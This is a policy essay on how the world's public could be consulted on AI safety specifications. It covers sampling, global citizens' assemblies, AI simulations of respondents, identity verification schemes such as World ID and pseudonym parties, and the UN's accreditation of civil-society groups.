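A world sample of 9,604 people would include about 1,700 Indians and almost certainly nobody from Tuvalu. To measure opinion in each UN member state to within five percentage points, the organizers would need up to 385 people per country, or about 74,000 in all. This would still cost far less than a referendum.

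The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to be in the sample and that everyone answers. There is no list of all human beings to draw from, and a larger sample doesn't correct for the people it misses. In the online vote example, interviewing a million internet users would give a very precise 55 per cent, but the right answer is 49 per cent.

A sample counts people's views equally, since each adult has the same chance of selection. But an adult who isn't selected cannot take part, however much the decision affects her. Most people who are selected will also spend only minutes answering. World Wide Views allowed more time before the 2015 climate summit in Paris, when 10,000 people in 76 countries spent a day in debates. *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) describes these as separate national debates, so a farmer in Bangladesh, for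 example, could not question a driver in the United States.

### A citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly gives people from different countries weeks to study a question together, but it has to be small. With 100 members, each stands for about 82 million people, so all but about 20 countries would get less than one seat on average. A group that makes up 1 per cent of humanity has a 37 per cent chance of having no members. If 54 per cent of humanity hold some view, there is about an 18 per cent chance that most members arrive holding the opposite one.

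Supporters of assemblies would say that matching humanity's opinions exactly is less important because members are there to listen to reasons and change their minds. An assembly with no member from Tuvalu could still protect Tuvalu if a speaker explained what a mistake in managing the climate would do to low islands. The members would then depend on whoever chose the speakers.

The first global citizens' assembly met online in 2021 to discuss climate change. Mellier and Wilson (2023), who helped organize this Global Assembly, wanted it to be a blueprint for a new part of global governance that a representative group of the world's citizens would own and lead. An algorithm picked 100 points on the globe, favouring places with more people. Near each point, a local organization recruited four to six candidates, and a second lottery chose one of them. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological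 Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the results. The 100 members came from 49 countries, including 18 each from China and India and five from the United States. They spent 68 hours on the subject over 11 weeks.

The Global Assembly included people who almost never take part in international decisions. Seventy members earned ten dollars a day or less, according to Democracy International's *Global Assembly*. About a third had never been to school. Members had translators, free internet access and compensation for their time, though some still had power cuts and poor translation.

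The lottery's selection of people was less random than its selection of places on the map. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between recruiters and members, but some recruiters relied on friends and acquaintances because of the pandemic, violence or lack of time. A recruiter in Latin America refused to approach strangers in the street: "Maybe in Europe you can do it, but here, no." People with connections to local charities therefore had a better chance of a seat.

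More worryingly, diverse people did not produce equally diverse arguments. When recruited, 32 per cent of the members did not think climate change was a global crisis, yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the discussions they studied. Some members may have changed their minds after hearing the evidence, which is part of the purpose of an assembly. Others may have kept quiet. Many members saw the facilitators as teachers and one another as classmates. The experts who chose the evidence also favoured action possible within five years, which left little room for radical criticism of economic growth. An assembly on AI could easily accept 1 in 10,000 as a normal level of risk if every expert treated it as one.

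The Global Assembly had little effect on decisions. Its organizers presented its declaration at the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow. António Guterres praised the project, but neither the summit nor any government formally endorsed the declaration. The share of members who thought the assembly would make a considerable difference fell from about 70 per cent at the start to just over 50 per cent after the summit.

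Internazionale's *Come governare le ia* (2026) blames the politicians for this, which is partly fair, but Conway-Lamb and colleagues show that the organizers' choices also mattered. The organizers wanted to stay independent, so they did not ask the UN climate body for a formal endorsement. Independence protected the members from pressure but also made them very easy to ignore. The organizers also published the declaration on the summit's first day, long after governments had settled most of their positions.

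### AI models that answer for people

An AI model could predict the answers of people nobody has reached, or play the part of a person in a negotiation. This would cost much less than the other methods, and the model could answer a thousand follow-up questions overnight. Yudkowsky and Russell imagined far better systems doing something similar.

Current language models seem to be poor substitutes for individuals. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues tested "digital twins" of Americans, made by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They compared the twins with the real people on 164 new measures and found an average correlation of about 0.2. At that level, a twin's answers explain only about 4 per cent of the differences between people.

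A team led by Joon Sung Park reported better results in 2024, after interviewing 1,052 Americans for two hours each. Its models reproduced the participants' survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. But an interviewer who has two hours with someone can ask directly what that person wants from AI.

Both teams studied Americans, who are probably among the easiest people for a model to imitate because so much of its training text is American. There is less evidence about other countries. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, cites a comparison by The Economist of 25 leading models with World Values Survey respondents in 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any society. They also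 tended to show less moral diversity than the world's people do.

The Economist compared the models' own apparent values with people's, so its results don't directly show how well a model could predict a Nigerian nurse's answers. They do suggest that simulated people might agree with one another too much. If 60 per cent of people wanted a strict limit on risk but a model's estimate was 90 per cent, the Nash compromise in the earlier three-country example would move from 0.6 to 0.9 of the way towards that limit. The other 40 per cent would lose most of their influence and might never find out why.

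Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels, contributors to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, criticise simulations that replace real participation with an algorithm's version of what citizens think. Models could still be useful for testing questions before real people answer them. But a person whose views are represented only by a model's predictions would be a party in only a limited sense, as in Yudkowsky's scheme.

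### What AI companies and non-profits have tried

Anthropic ran its exercise with 1,000 Americans in 2023, in partnership with the Collective Intelligence Project, and then trained a model on the rules the participants had chosen. Landemore points out that in some areas this model gave less biased answers than one trained on the company's own principles. The exercise had little direct effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, written by a small internal team with advice from Claude and a few outside experts.

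Anthropic has also shown that a company can hear from many people quickly. In 2025 its AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages within a week. It asked, among other things, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Everyone interviewed already used Claude, so the interviews missed people who can't afford AI or don't want to use it.

Meta went further towards deliberation in 2022, when nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality in small online groups. It held two more forums, on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people. In 2023, OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to develop ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach would allow.

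The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues are independent of any one developer. Participants answer questions in their own words and vote on other people's answers, which lets them raise points the organizers hadn't thought of. But the eighth round had about 16 people per country, so the margin of error for one country would be about 25 percentage points even if the sample were random. Developers and governments are not required to use the results.

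A citizens' assembly on AI has taken longer to set up. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly that Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others had backed at its launch in 2024. The assembly was to start with climate change and take up AI in early 2026. In September 2026, Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that the Global Citizens' Assembly supports, was still working with others to design community assemblies about AI.

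The UN came closer to a worldwide consultation in 2026, when it prepared for its Geneva session. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that individuals as well as organizations sent the 1,500 or so written submissions. But people had to know about the process and have time to write, which probably excluded nearly everyone.

### The Noema proposal

In an August 2026 article in the magazine Noema, Landemore proposes using AI chatbots to consult people around the world. She would rather hold in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible if there were several years to do it, but she fears there may not be. She argues that only AI companies can reach enough people quickly. OpenAI, Google and Meta each report roughly a billion monthly users for their chatbots.

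The chatbots would ask people what they want AI to do for them, if anything, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. Landemore's plan has three tiers:

1. AI models turn the answers into a short interim statement within months, and report where regions disagree.
2. People discuss and correct the statement with one another online, with AI facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, send their results to a global citizens' assembly, which can ratify, change or replace the earlier text.

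If AI develops as fast as she fears, the world would at least have the first statement. The later tiers would gradually replace that statement if AI develops more slowly.

The three companies' chatbots reach an impressive number of people, but fewer than their combined user counts suggest, because many people use more than one. The companies also do not offer them in mainland China, which has about 17 per cent of the world's population. Landemore concedes that the participants might be unrepresentative and that this would limit the result's legitimacy. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. But American women did not gain a nationwide right to vote until 1920, more than 130 years after the Constitution was written, and people whom the first tier leaves out of an AI specification may not have that long to wait.

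Another objection is that a chatbot may influence the views it is supposed to record. ERR's *LSE uuring* reports on an article by London School of Economics researchers, who argue that chatbots help form people's political arguments, often without people noticing. If a chatbot suggests wording to someone who is unsure what to say about AI, her answer will partly reflect the design choices of the chatbot's developer. Landemore suggests having several models debate one another to leave a record of their disagreements, but admits that a few companies would still control all the models.

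Il Riformista's *Rappresentanza, l'intelligenza artificiale parla con tutti (e per conto di nessuno)* criticises a similar argument that Landemore made in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. An AI mediator looks for a midpoint, whereas a trade union exists partly to refuse the midpoint until the terms are fair. A billion people who each talk to a chatbot alone also cannot organize against the company that runs it. This seems a strong objection to the first tier. It is weaker against the others, where people meet, though they still could not threaten a strike.

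The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* argues that Landemore's broader theory, which would replace elected politicians with ordinary citizens, would remove much of what makes a system democratic. The Noema plan leaves elected governments in place, so someone could reject her theory and still support the consultation.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose a different job for a citizens' assembly, which is to help rival AI companies trust one another. They describe the AI race as a Stag Hunt, as ARIA's model does. They think inspectors hired by the companies can't create enough trust, but an assembly independent of companies and governments could. The assembly would still need inspectors, because a hundred ordinary people can't tell from a computer log whether a company has slowed down. They could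 perhaps judge whether the inspectors were independent.

### Who asks the question and who has to act

Every method requires someone to write the questions. Landemore's three questions are broad enough for people to say what they care about, but the answers would not fill in Dalrymple's formula. If most people say that AI must never harm children, somebody still has to define harm and choose a probability. The people who do this could make most of the important decisions after the public has answered.

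One safeguard would be to take the formal text back to the same people with examples of what it would permit. They might notice that a system could satisfy the clause on children while persuading teenagers to stop seeing their friends. This would take more than one meeting, so it would be hard to do in a referendum and much easier in an assembly.

It also helps if someone with power has promised to respond, but nobody can make that promise on behalf of the whole world. After a citizens' assembly recommended changing Ireland's abortion law, the government held a referendum in 2018, and voters approved the change by about two to one. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others.

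Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, asks leaders to create "docking points", where they would have to hear and consider the results of public deliberation. They would not have to act on the results, but this is still more than the Global Assembly had in Glasgow. Landemore wants the UN to convene the final assembly, and expects its text to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. Such a text might shape what governments and companies put in a specification, but they would still be the ones to adopt it, so individuals could influence the specification but not vote on it.

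An assembly might have more control if it set limits before officials acted and checked the officials' work afterwards, two of the tasks that *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends. For example, it could require every specification to cover certain harms, then examine each accident that a certified system caused and say whether the limits had been wrong. The 2021 assembly could not have examined accidents in this way because it broke up after 11 weeks.

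## Whether each person can be counted only once

If people can send their views on a safety specification over the internet, one person can send the same view thousands of times under different names. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stop internet providers from favouring some websites over others. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one 19-year-old student had sent 7.7 million of them.

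Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one actor gains extra influence by posing as many participants. The damage depends on the decision rule. If 1 per cent of the votes in a world referendum were fake and all on the same side, they could reverse any result in which the real majority was below about 50.5 per cent. If every participant had a veto, a single fake participant could block any decision.

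### Why false identities are hard to rule out

The term comes from *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur, a Microsoft researcher. It concerns networks of computers, such as those that keep copies of a file on several machines in case one fails. If one person secretly runs all the machines, the extra copies give no protection. A computer on the network receives only messages, so it can't directly determine whether two identities belong to two machines or one.

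A system that tries to count each person only once can rely on a trusted authority to certify identities, on its own tests, or on identities it has already accepted to vouch for others. Douceur proved that testing and vouching both have serious weaknesses.

The only direct way for two identities to show that they are distinct is to do something that one participant couldn't do alone. For example, the computer could give each identity a hard puzzle with a short deadline. But someone with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants. If the computer tests identities at different times, even a weak cheat can solve the puzzles one after another and pass as any number of participants.

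Vouching lets cheats help each other. If a newcomer needs five vouchers, five cheats can admit as many false identities as they like. Even a single weak cheat can show a different identity to each group of five honest participants, if the groups do their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest participants, the cheat can get 200 identities this way.

Without an authority, a system can prevent people from holding several identities only if participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests every identity at the same time, and a newcomer needs more people to vouch for them than there are cheats in the whole system. Douceur thought these conditions were unrealistic for any large network. But people do have nearly equal amounts of one resource, since each has one body. Methods for counting people therefore tend to rely on an authority, on people's bodies or on both.

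### Human, single and anonymous

The organizers of a world vote would want to know that each voter is human and has only one account, but nobody should be able to tell who cast a given vote. A method can achieve one of these without the others. The distorted letters that websites ask visitors to read were meant to keep out software, but AI can now often read them. Even when this worked, it did not stop one person from opening many accounts.

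A passport check is much better evidence that the voter is a real person who has not already voted. But if the website stores the passport number beside the vote, a government that obtains the records will know who voted against it. People might then be afraid to vote honestly on whether AI systems should be allowed to help the police find a government's critics.

If only adults can vote, the organizers also have to check ages, which many tests of humanity don't do.

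### Identity documents

The obvious method is to use documents that governments already issue. An official or a machine compares the applicant's face with the document's photo and checks that nobody has used its number before. Many passports contain a chip with the issuing government's digital signature, which is very hard to forge.

The weak point of an identity document is usually the evidence used to get it, which for a passport is a birth certificate or an older identity card. Bryan Ford points out in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) that a fraudster may need to fool or bribe only one clerk to start a second set of identity papers, and nothing in the first set reveals the second. An honest person with French and Moroccan citizenship can also hold two valid passports, and would get two votes unless the two countries compared their records.

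Others would get no vote at all because they have no official proof of identity. The World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification* puts their number at more than 800 million, or about one in ten people. The number was just over a billion in 2017. Over half of the 800 million are children whose births nobody registered, so a smaller share of adults lack documents. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported in 2025 that 95 per cent of adults in low- and middle-income countries have ID.

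Requiring ID would exclude some groups more than others. Only about 80 per cent of adults in sub-Saharan Africa have ID, and in Niger the gap in ID ownership between men and women is as large as 20 percentage points. An online vote would probably exclude far more people, because 2.9 billion people have no access to a digital ID that works for online transactions. A government could also exclude people on purpose, as Myanmar might do to the Rohingya.

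### Iris scans and World ID

World ID is the best-known attempt to count people without relying on governments. It comes from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. An applicant looks into a metal sphere called an Orb, which photographs both irises. Software turns the images into "iris codes" and compares them with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If there is no close match, the applicant gets a digital credential. In many countries, the company has also paid people in its own cryptocurrency.

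The method relies on the Orb to photograph real eyes and on the company not to invent people. Ford notes that hackers have fooled biometric scanners with patterned contact lenses. A corrupt insider who controls a scanner could do worse by registering made-up irises, which would match nobody and so pass the duplicate check. Some people cannot use the method because their eyes are missing or damaged.

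An iris is also like a password that its owner can never change. World says that it does not store names or images, and that it splits the encrypted codes between several systems. Regulators have not been satisfied:

- **Kenya:** The data protection authority found that the company had not assessed the risks to privacy before it began scanning, and that paying people with tokens meant their consent was not properly voluntary. In January 2026 it confirmed that the company had obeyed its 2025 orders and deleted Kenyans' biometric data (Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another*).
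- **Spain:** The authority stopped the scans in March 2024. World tried to return in February 2026 but halted after four days, when the authority warned that its plans might break the law. This was a warning and not a new ban, as El Periódico's *World, la empresa que escanea el iris, frena su actividad en España* (2026) explains.
- **Colombia:** The regulator opened a case in 2025 and has since made its order final. The company must close its scanning operations and delete every iris code, and an independent body must certify the deletion (ENTER.CO's *SIC confirma el cierre de World Foundation en Colombia*).

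The Colombian decision would create difficulties for any worldwide scheme of this kind. The company argued that encrypted fragments were no longer personal data, but the regulator replied that they still were, because the system could still identify the person. Any system that checks for duplicates has to recognise people who come back, so better encryption may not remove the objection.

World ID also covers only a small fraction of humanity. It had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and about 12 million by mid-2025, or roughly 0.15 per cent of the world's people. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*, from June 2026, mentions 450 million users. That figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, and would still be only about 5 per cent of humanity.

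The same article reports that Tools for Humanity will concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, reduce its presence in most other markets, and charge apps that use the service. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that the company was offering World ID to banks by October. This plan makes the company less likely to reach a village in Niger, though it may be sensible for the business.

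### Checking one person against eight billion

Biometric systems also have a mathematical problem at this scale. A phone compares its owner's face with one stored record, but a worldwide register would have to compare each newcomer with everybody. If p is the probability that two different people falsely match, and there are N records, the chance that a newcomer matches at least one stranger is

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-pN}$$

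With eight billion records, treating the comparisons as independent, the results are:

| False-match rate | Expected false matches per newcomer | Chance of a wrong flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | Practically 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 99.97% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | 0.8% |

Ford estimated that a good single test, such as one iris or one fingerprint, has a false-match rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. India's Aadhaar programme, which has registered over a billion people, combines ten fingerprints and two irises to keep false matches manageable.

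Combining tests greatly reduces false matches. If each iris has a false-match rate of one in a million and the two are independent, requiring both to match lowers the rate to one in a trillion. But the system then misses more real duplicates. If each iris has a 2 per cent chance of not matching its own earlier scan, about 4 per cent of people who try to enrol twice will succeed. A cheat might improve those odds by disguising one eye.

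Even at one in a trillion, the register would wrongly flag about 32 million people as it grew from nothing to eight billion. (The share is lower than 0.8 per cent because early applicants are compared with fewer records.) At ten minutes each, 3,000 officials could review all the cases in about a year. But if one person in a thousand tried to enrol twice and the system caught nearly all of them, it would also flag about 8 million real duplicates, and about 80 per cent of those flagged would be innocent. The officials could not tell which ones from the iris codes alone, so they would probably ask for identity documents, which some of the innocent people won't have.

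### People vouching for one another

BrightID and Proof of Humanity ask people to vouch for each other. BrightID's users connect with people they know, and software checks the resulting network for suspicious patterns. An applicant to Proof of Humanity submits a short video and a deposit, and someone already on the register has to vouch for them. Anyone can then challenge the entry, and a panel of online jurors settles the dispute.

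These systems don't need a government or an iris scanner, but they depend on their members' honesty and judgement. Friends can reliably confirm that somebody exists, but they are much less able to confirm that she has only one account, because she can avoid mentioning a second. Her colleagues might honestly vouch for one account and her choir for the other. Ford adds that many people have good reasons to keep parts of their lives separate, and that asking friends to check for secret identities would encourage them to spy on each other.

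Software can look for a large cluster of accounts with many links to one another and few to everyone else. This catches a careless cheat who creates 10,000 false accounts that all vouch for each other, but it is unlikely to catch 10,000 people who each make one extra account and connect it to real friends. It may also flag a remote village, because the villagers mostly know one another. Requiring a deposit for each account doesn't solve the problem either, since a sum large enough to deter a rich cheat would exclude most poor people.

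Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022, so nobody knows how well the method would work for billions.

### Everyone in one place at one time

Ford prefers the pseudonym party, a method he helped invent. People gather in a closed-off space, such as a park, and guards close the entrances at a set time. People then leave one at a time, and an organizer scans a random code from each person's phone or a piece of paper. The organizers publish the list of codes, and anyone who watched can check that there are no more codes than people who left. Each code works as an anonymous token until the next gathering.

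Nobody has to show identification, and people can wear masks. The method works as long as every park in the world has the same deadline, because a person can't be in two parks at once. It therefore comes close to meeting Douceur's condition that all checks happen at the same time.

Holding the event at the same time everywhere would be very inconvenient. Noon in one country is 3 a.m. in another, so Ford suggests changing the hour from one event to the next. If scanning takes ten seconds per person and should finish within three hours, six billion adults would need about 5.6 million queues, several times the number of polling stations in India's 2024 election. Prisoners, nurses on duty and people who can't leave home would miss out. Ford would let some people prove that they were elsewhere at the time by agreeing to location tracking, but they would lose some privacy.

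Organizers could also invent a gathering and use AI to fake the video. To prevent this, Ford proposes a secret lottery to choose volunteers from other places, who would attend and report. This might work well in Switzerland, but a dictator could refuse the volunteers visas and announce that 30 million people had attended.

Another problem is that children have bodies too. A couple with five children could leave the park with seven tokens, unless somebody checked ages.

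Ford concludes that pseudonym parties are the only method that could plausibly be inclusive, equal, secure and private. He admits that he judged the other methods by his own goals rather than their designers'. His criticisms of the alternatives are persuasive, but nobody has held a worldwide pseudonym party, so there is no comparable evidence of how one would fail.

### Proving membership without giving a name

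Cryptography can separate the check that a voter is a real person from the vote itself, whichever method is used for the check. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that lets someone prove to a website that they are a person without revealing anything else about themselves. An issuer, such as a government or a charity, gives each person at most one credential.

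The credential can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. A friend can convince him that they differ without revealing which is red. He repeatedly puts them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them to her again. Each time, she says whether he swapped them. If she were guessing, she would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts.

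A vote could work like this:

1. The voter's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key.
2. The issuer checks that it has not enrolled her before, then adds her public key to a list of valid ones.
3. When she votes, her phone proves that it holds the secret key for some public key on the list, without revealing which one.
4. The phone also sends a number called a nullifier, and proves that it calculated the number from the same secret key.

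The nullifier is

$$n=H(\text{secret key},\ \text{name of the vote})$$

where H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If she votes twice, the same nullifier appears twice and the second vote doesn't count. In a different vote she has a different nullifier, so nobody can use it to link the two. Even an issuer that works with the vote's organizers can't trace her through the credential, though they might still recognise her internet connection.

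Privacy makes lost credentials harder to replace. If the issuer doesn't know which key belongs to a voter, it can't cancel the key when her phone is stolen. If it gives her a new key anyway, she could falsely report her phone lost and vote twice. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials could expire quickly, which would also limit the use of dead people's credentials. About 60 million people die each year, so if credentials lasted ten years without renewal, relatives or thieves could cast hundreds of millions of dead people's votes.

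Adler and colleagues also want several issuers, so that no single one can dictate terms to everybody. Each issuer would give a person only one credential, but someone who enrols with five issuers would have five. That is good enough to stop someone from posing as 10,000 people on social media. It wouldn't give everyone one vote, because people with the time and documents to enrol everywhere would have the most votes. A world vote could accept credentials from only one issuer, but then that issuer could deny people a vote by refusing to enrol them.

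### False citizens, bought votes and AI agents

A zero-knowledge proof shows only that a key is on the list. If the issuer has added a million keys for people who don't exist, whoever holds those keys can produce a valid proof with each one.

Governments would be the most worrying issuers in this respect, since outsiders would check for false voters using population records that the governments themselves keep. A country with 100 million adults could probably add 2 million false ones without exceeding the uncertainty in its own census. Inspectors could visit a random sample of the supposed voters, but they would need the government's cooperation and someone who can match keys to addresses. Matching them would weaken the privacy that the cryptography was meant to provide.

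Real people can also sell their votes. If six billion people voted and the result was 51% to 49%, a buyer would have to change just over 60 million votes to reverse it. At $10 each, that would cost about $600 million, a small sum to someone for whom the specification is worth trillions. In Kenya in 2023, people queued for hours to have their irises scanned in return for tokens worth about $50.

Ford proposes a partial remedy. At a pseudonym party, each voter would enter a private booth where a machine prints one real token and several fake ones. Only the voter knows which is real. She can sell a fake to a vote buyer, who can't tell the difference, and use the real one as she likes. If a violent husband is waiting outside, she can assign her vote to someone she trusts before she leaves the booth. Ford was still working on the design, and it wouldn't help someone who enrols and votes on a phone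 at home with her husband beside her.

People may also rent out their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever one credential can open many accounts, with people proving they are human and then handing the accounts to software. Limiting each credential to one account makes this less profitable. But in a world vote, someone could still rent a million credentials from a million people, and the count would look normal. Regular checks that the original holder still has the credential would help, but they would also make voting harder for honest people.

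AI agents make it easier to hand over an account without selling it. In March 2026 World introduced AgentKit, which lets AI agents act for verified humans. Adler and colleagues see a benefit in linking agents to people, because a website can suspend the person behind an agent that misbehaves. But the link doesn't show whether the person or the agent made a decision. If a woman tells her agent to read the specification and choose her vote, she has still voted only once. Many people already follow the advice of a newspaper or a union, and it would be odd to forbid them to follow an AI's.

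A more troubling possibility is that many people use the same agent. If 500 million voters let one company's assistant decide how they vote, a small change to that assistant could shift more votes than anyone could afford to buy. Even a perfect test of uniqueness would not detect this, because each vote would come from a different real person.

### Checking a sample instead

Most of these problems are smaller if the organizers consult a random sample. With about 9,600 people to check instead of six billion, the organizers could spend a day on each person, visiting their home and talking to their neighbours. Biometrics would also work much better, because a sample of 9,604 contains only about 46 million pairs of people. At a false-match rate of one in a billion, the chance of any false match would be less than 5 per cent.

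The organizers still need a fair way to choose the sample. If they draw names from a register, someone with ten false entries is ten times as likely to be picked. But with six billion entries, a cheat would need more than 600,000 false ones to expect one place in the sample, and would then have to produce a person to fill it. The organizers can avoid a register by choosing random locations on a map, as the Global Assembly did, if they can stop recruiters from picking their friends.

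Sampling makes bribery much cheaper. In a sample of 9,604 people split 51% to 49%, a briber would have to change only 97 votes to reverse the result, compared with just over 60 million in the referendum. The organizers could protect the members by keeping their names secret, but outsiders would then have to trust the organizers' claim that the members exist.

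## Who decides which organizations speak for civil society

An international body that gives seats to civil-society groups needs accreditation, a procedure for deciding which organizations may take part, because it is much easier for someone to found a second organization than to pass as a second person. Whoever runs that procedure has a lot of power over which views reach the body.

### Consultative status at the United Nations

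The UN's main procedure leads to "consultative status" with the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a body of 54 states that coordinates UN work on economic and social issues. Consultative status doesn't include a vote. Its benefits include passes to UN buildings and the right to take part formally in meetings of bodies such as the Human Rights Council, as Scannella (2026), in *Safeguarding Civil Society Space at the United Nations*, explains. The rules are in resolution 1996/31, ECOSOC's *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996). An applicant must:

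- have existed for at least two years and work on subjects the Council deals with
- have a headquarters, an executive officer and a democratically adopted constitution
- answer to its members, who control it through votes or another democratic and transparent process
- get most of its money from its members or national branches, or explain why it doesn't
- declare any support from a government.

An organization does not qualify if a government founded it. But a government may appoint some of an organization's members, as long as this doesn't interfere with what the organization says.

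There are three categories, with different rights at Council meetings:

| Category | Intended for | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| General | Large organizations that cover most of the Council's subjects in many countries | Attend, propose agenda items, submit statements of up to 2,000 words |
| Special | Organizations with expertise in a few subjects | Attend, submit statements of up to 500 words |
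| Roster | Organizations that can contribute occasionally | Attend meetings in their own field, submit statements if invited |

The Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations, which has 19 member states, reviews the applications and recommends which ones the Council should accept. The Council elects this committee every four years. African states have five seats, Eastern European states have two, and the Asia-Pacific, Latin American and Western groups have four each.

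Organizations with general or special status must report on their work every four years, and the committee can recommend changing or ending their status. The committee is also behind on reviewing these reports. At its session in May and June 2026, it dealt with 521 of the 714 reports it had to consider, according to the UN (2026) transcript of the closing meeting.

### How a question becomes a refusal

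If a committee member asks an applicant a question, the application usually waits until the next session. Each of the 19 member states can therefore come close to vetoing an application by asking another question at each of the two sessions a year. If each member independently questioned only one applicant in 20, about 62 per cent of applications would be delayed (1 − 0.95¹⁹).

The International Service for Human Rights, a non-profit that helps campaigners use the UN, counts the results of each session. The figures for 2026 come from ISHR's *NGO Committee revokes status for accredited groups through gravely concerning process* and ISHR's *UN NGO Committee resumed session*:

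| Session | New applications | Approved | Applications deferred earlier | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 237 | 148 (62%) | 381 | 66 (17%) |
| May | 102 | 71 (70%) | 361 | 19 (5%) |

ISHR called the 5 per cent a record low. The committee approved 19 per cent of all applications in May, not much worse than the 22 per cent in the same session two years before (103 of 476, in ECOSOC's *Report of the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations on its 2024 resumed session* (2024)). Most new applicants are approved at the first attempt, but if the 2026 rates continued and were the same for everyone, nearly half of those not approved at their first session would still be waiting three years later.

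Some organizations are probably deferred more often than others. In a joint statement published by APC, non-governmental organizations call repeated deferrals "de facto rejections" and say that these particularly affect groups working on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to CIVICUS Lens' *The UN NGO Committee*, China, India and Pakistan together asked almost half of the 647 questions in January. By ISHR's count, they asked more than half of the questions in May.

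Some organizations have waited for years:

- The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited 15 years because of persistent questions from India.
- The Committee to Protect Journalists waited four years, until 2016, as Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey among repressive states poised to control UN NGO access* notes.
- A Philippine group that investigates organized crime has waited since January 2018. In January 2026 the committee had just recommended it when the Philippine government, which isn't a member, said that the group had lost its registration. The committee asked another question, and the group went into a ninth year of deferral.

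In May the committee closed 49 applications because the applicants had stopped answering. Two of these applicants had answered for more than eight years before they stopped.

The Council can overrule the committee. In July 2022 the United States proposed admitting six groups that the committee had blocked for years, including the foundation that runs Wikipedia. Singh (2022) reports that India and six other states voted against the proposal, but it passed. The Dalit network also got its status from the Council that year, after campaigners took its case there. But this route depends on support from a powerful state. In January 2026 the United States asked no questions and hardly took part in the committee's work.

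### Governments choosing their critics

The main problem with the committee is that governments decide which of their own critics may speak. In April 2026 the Council elected the members for 2027 to 2030. ISHR's *Uncompetitive election lands 13 States with troubled relationship with civil society* reports only 20 candidates for the 19 seats, because four of the five regional groups nominated only as many states as they had seats. Only the Eastern European seats were contested, and Belarus lost to Estonia and Ukraine. The CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms, rates civil society in 13 of the 19 elected states as "closed" or "repressed". According to Democracy Without Borders, Freedom House rates only five of the 19 as free. These organizations want easier access for groups like themselves, but the record of deferrals supports their judgements.

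The resolution makes the problem worse. It requires the committee to consult a national group's home government before admitting the group, and a group can lose its status for "politically motivated acts" against a member state that conflict with the UN Charter.

In January 2026, Algeria accused one group of making politically motivated statements and another, CIRAC, of selling passes to UN buildings. Four days later, the committee voted 11 to 4 to recommend expelling the first group and suspending CIRAC for a year. CIRAC's reply had arrived in French that morning, and Switzerland asked for time to translate it. If CIRAC was selling passes, it deserved to be suspended, but four days was far too short to find out. The Council had the final decision on both groups.

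Accreditation by states may also let in groups that the committee should keep out. The UN Special Rapporteur on human rights defenders and other UN experts have said in a statement that some states promote government-organized groups, and that these crowd out authentic voices.

Letting a committee of governments choose the organizations for a worldwide safety specification would be a poor method. A group with evidence that AI systems help police find dissidents would have to apply to a committee that might include the government those police work for.

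Maithili Pai of ISHR suggests letting UN staff assess applications on technical grounds, or giving the applications to independent experts. She also wants to limit states' questions to the grounds in the resolution. Some states would lose power under any of these reforms and strongly oppose them.

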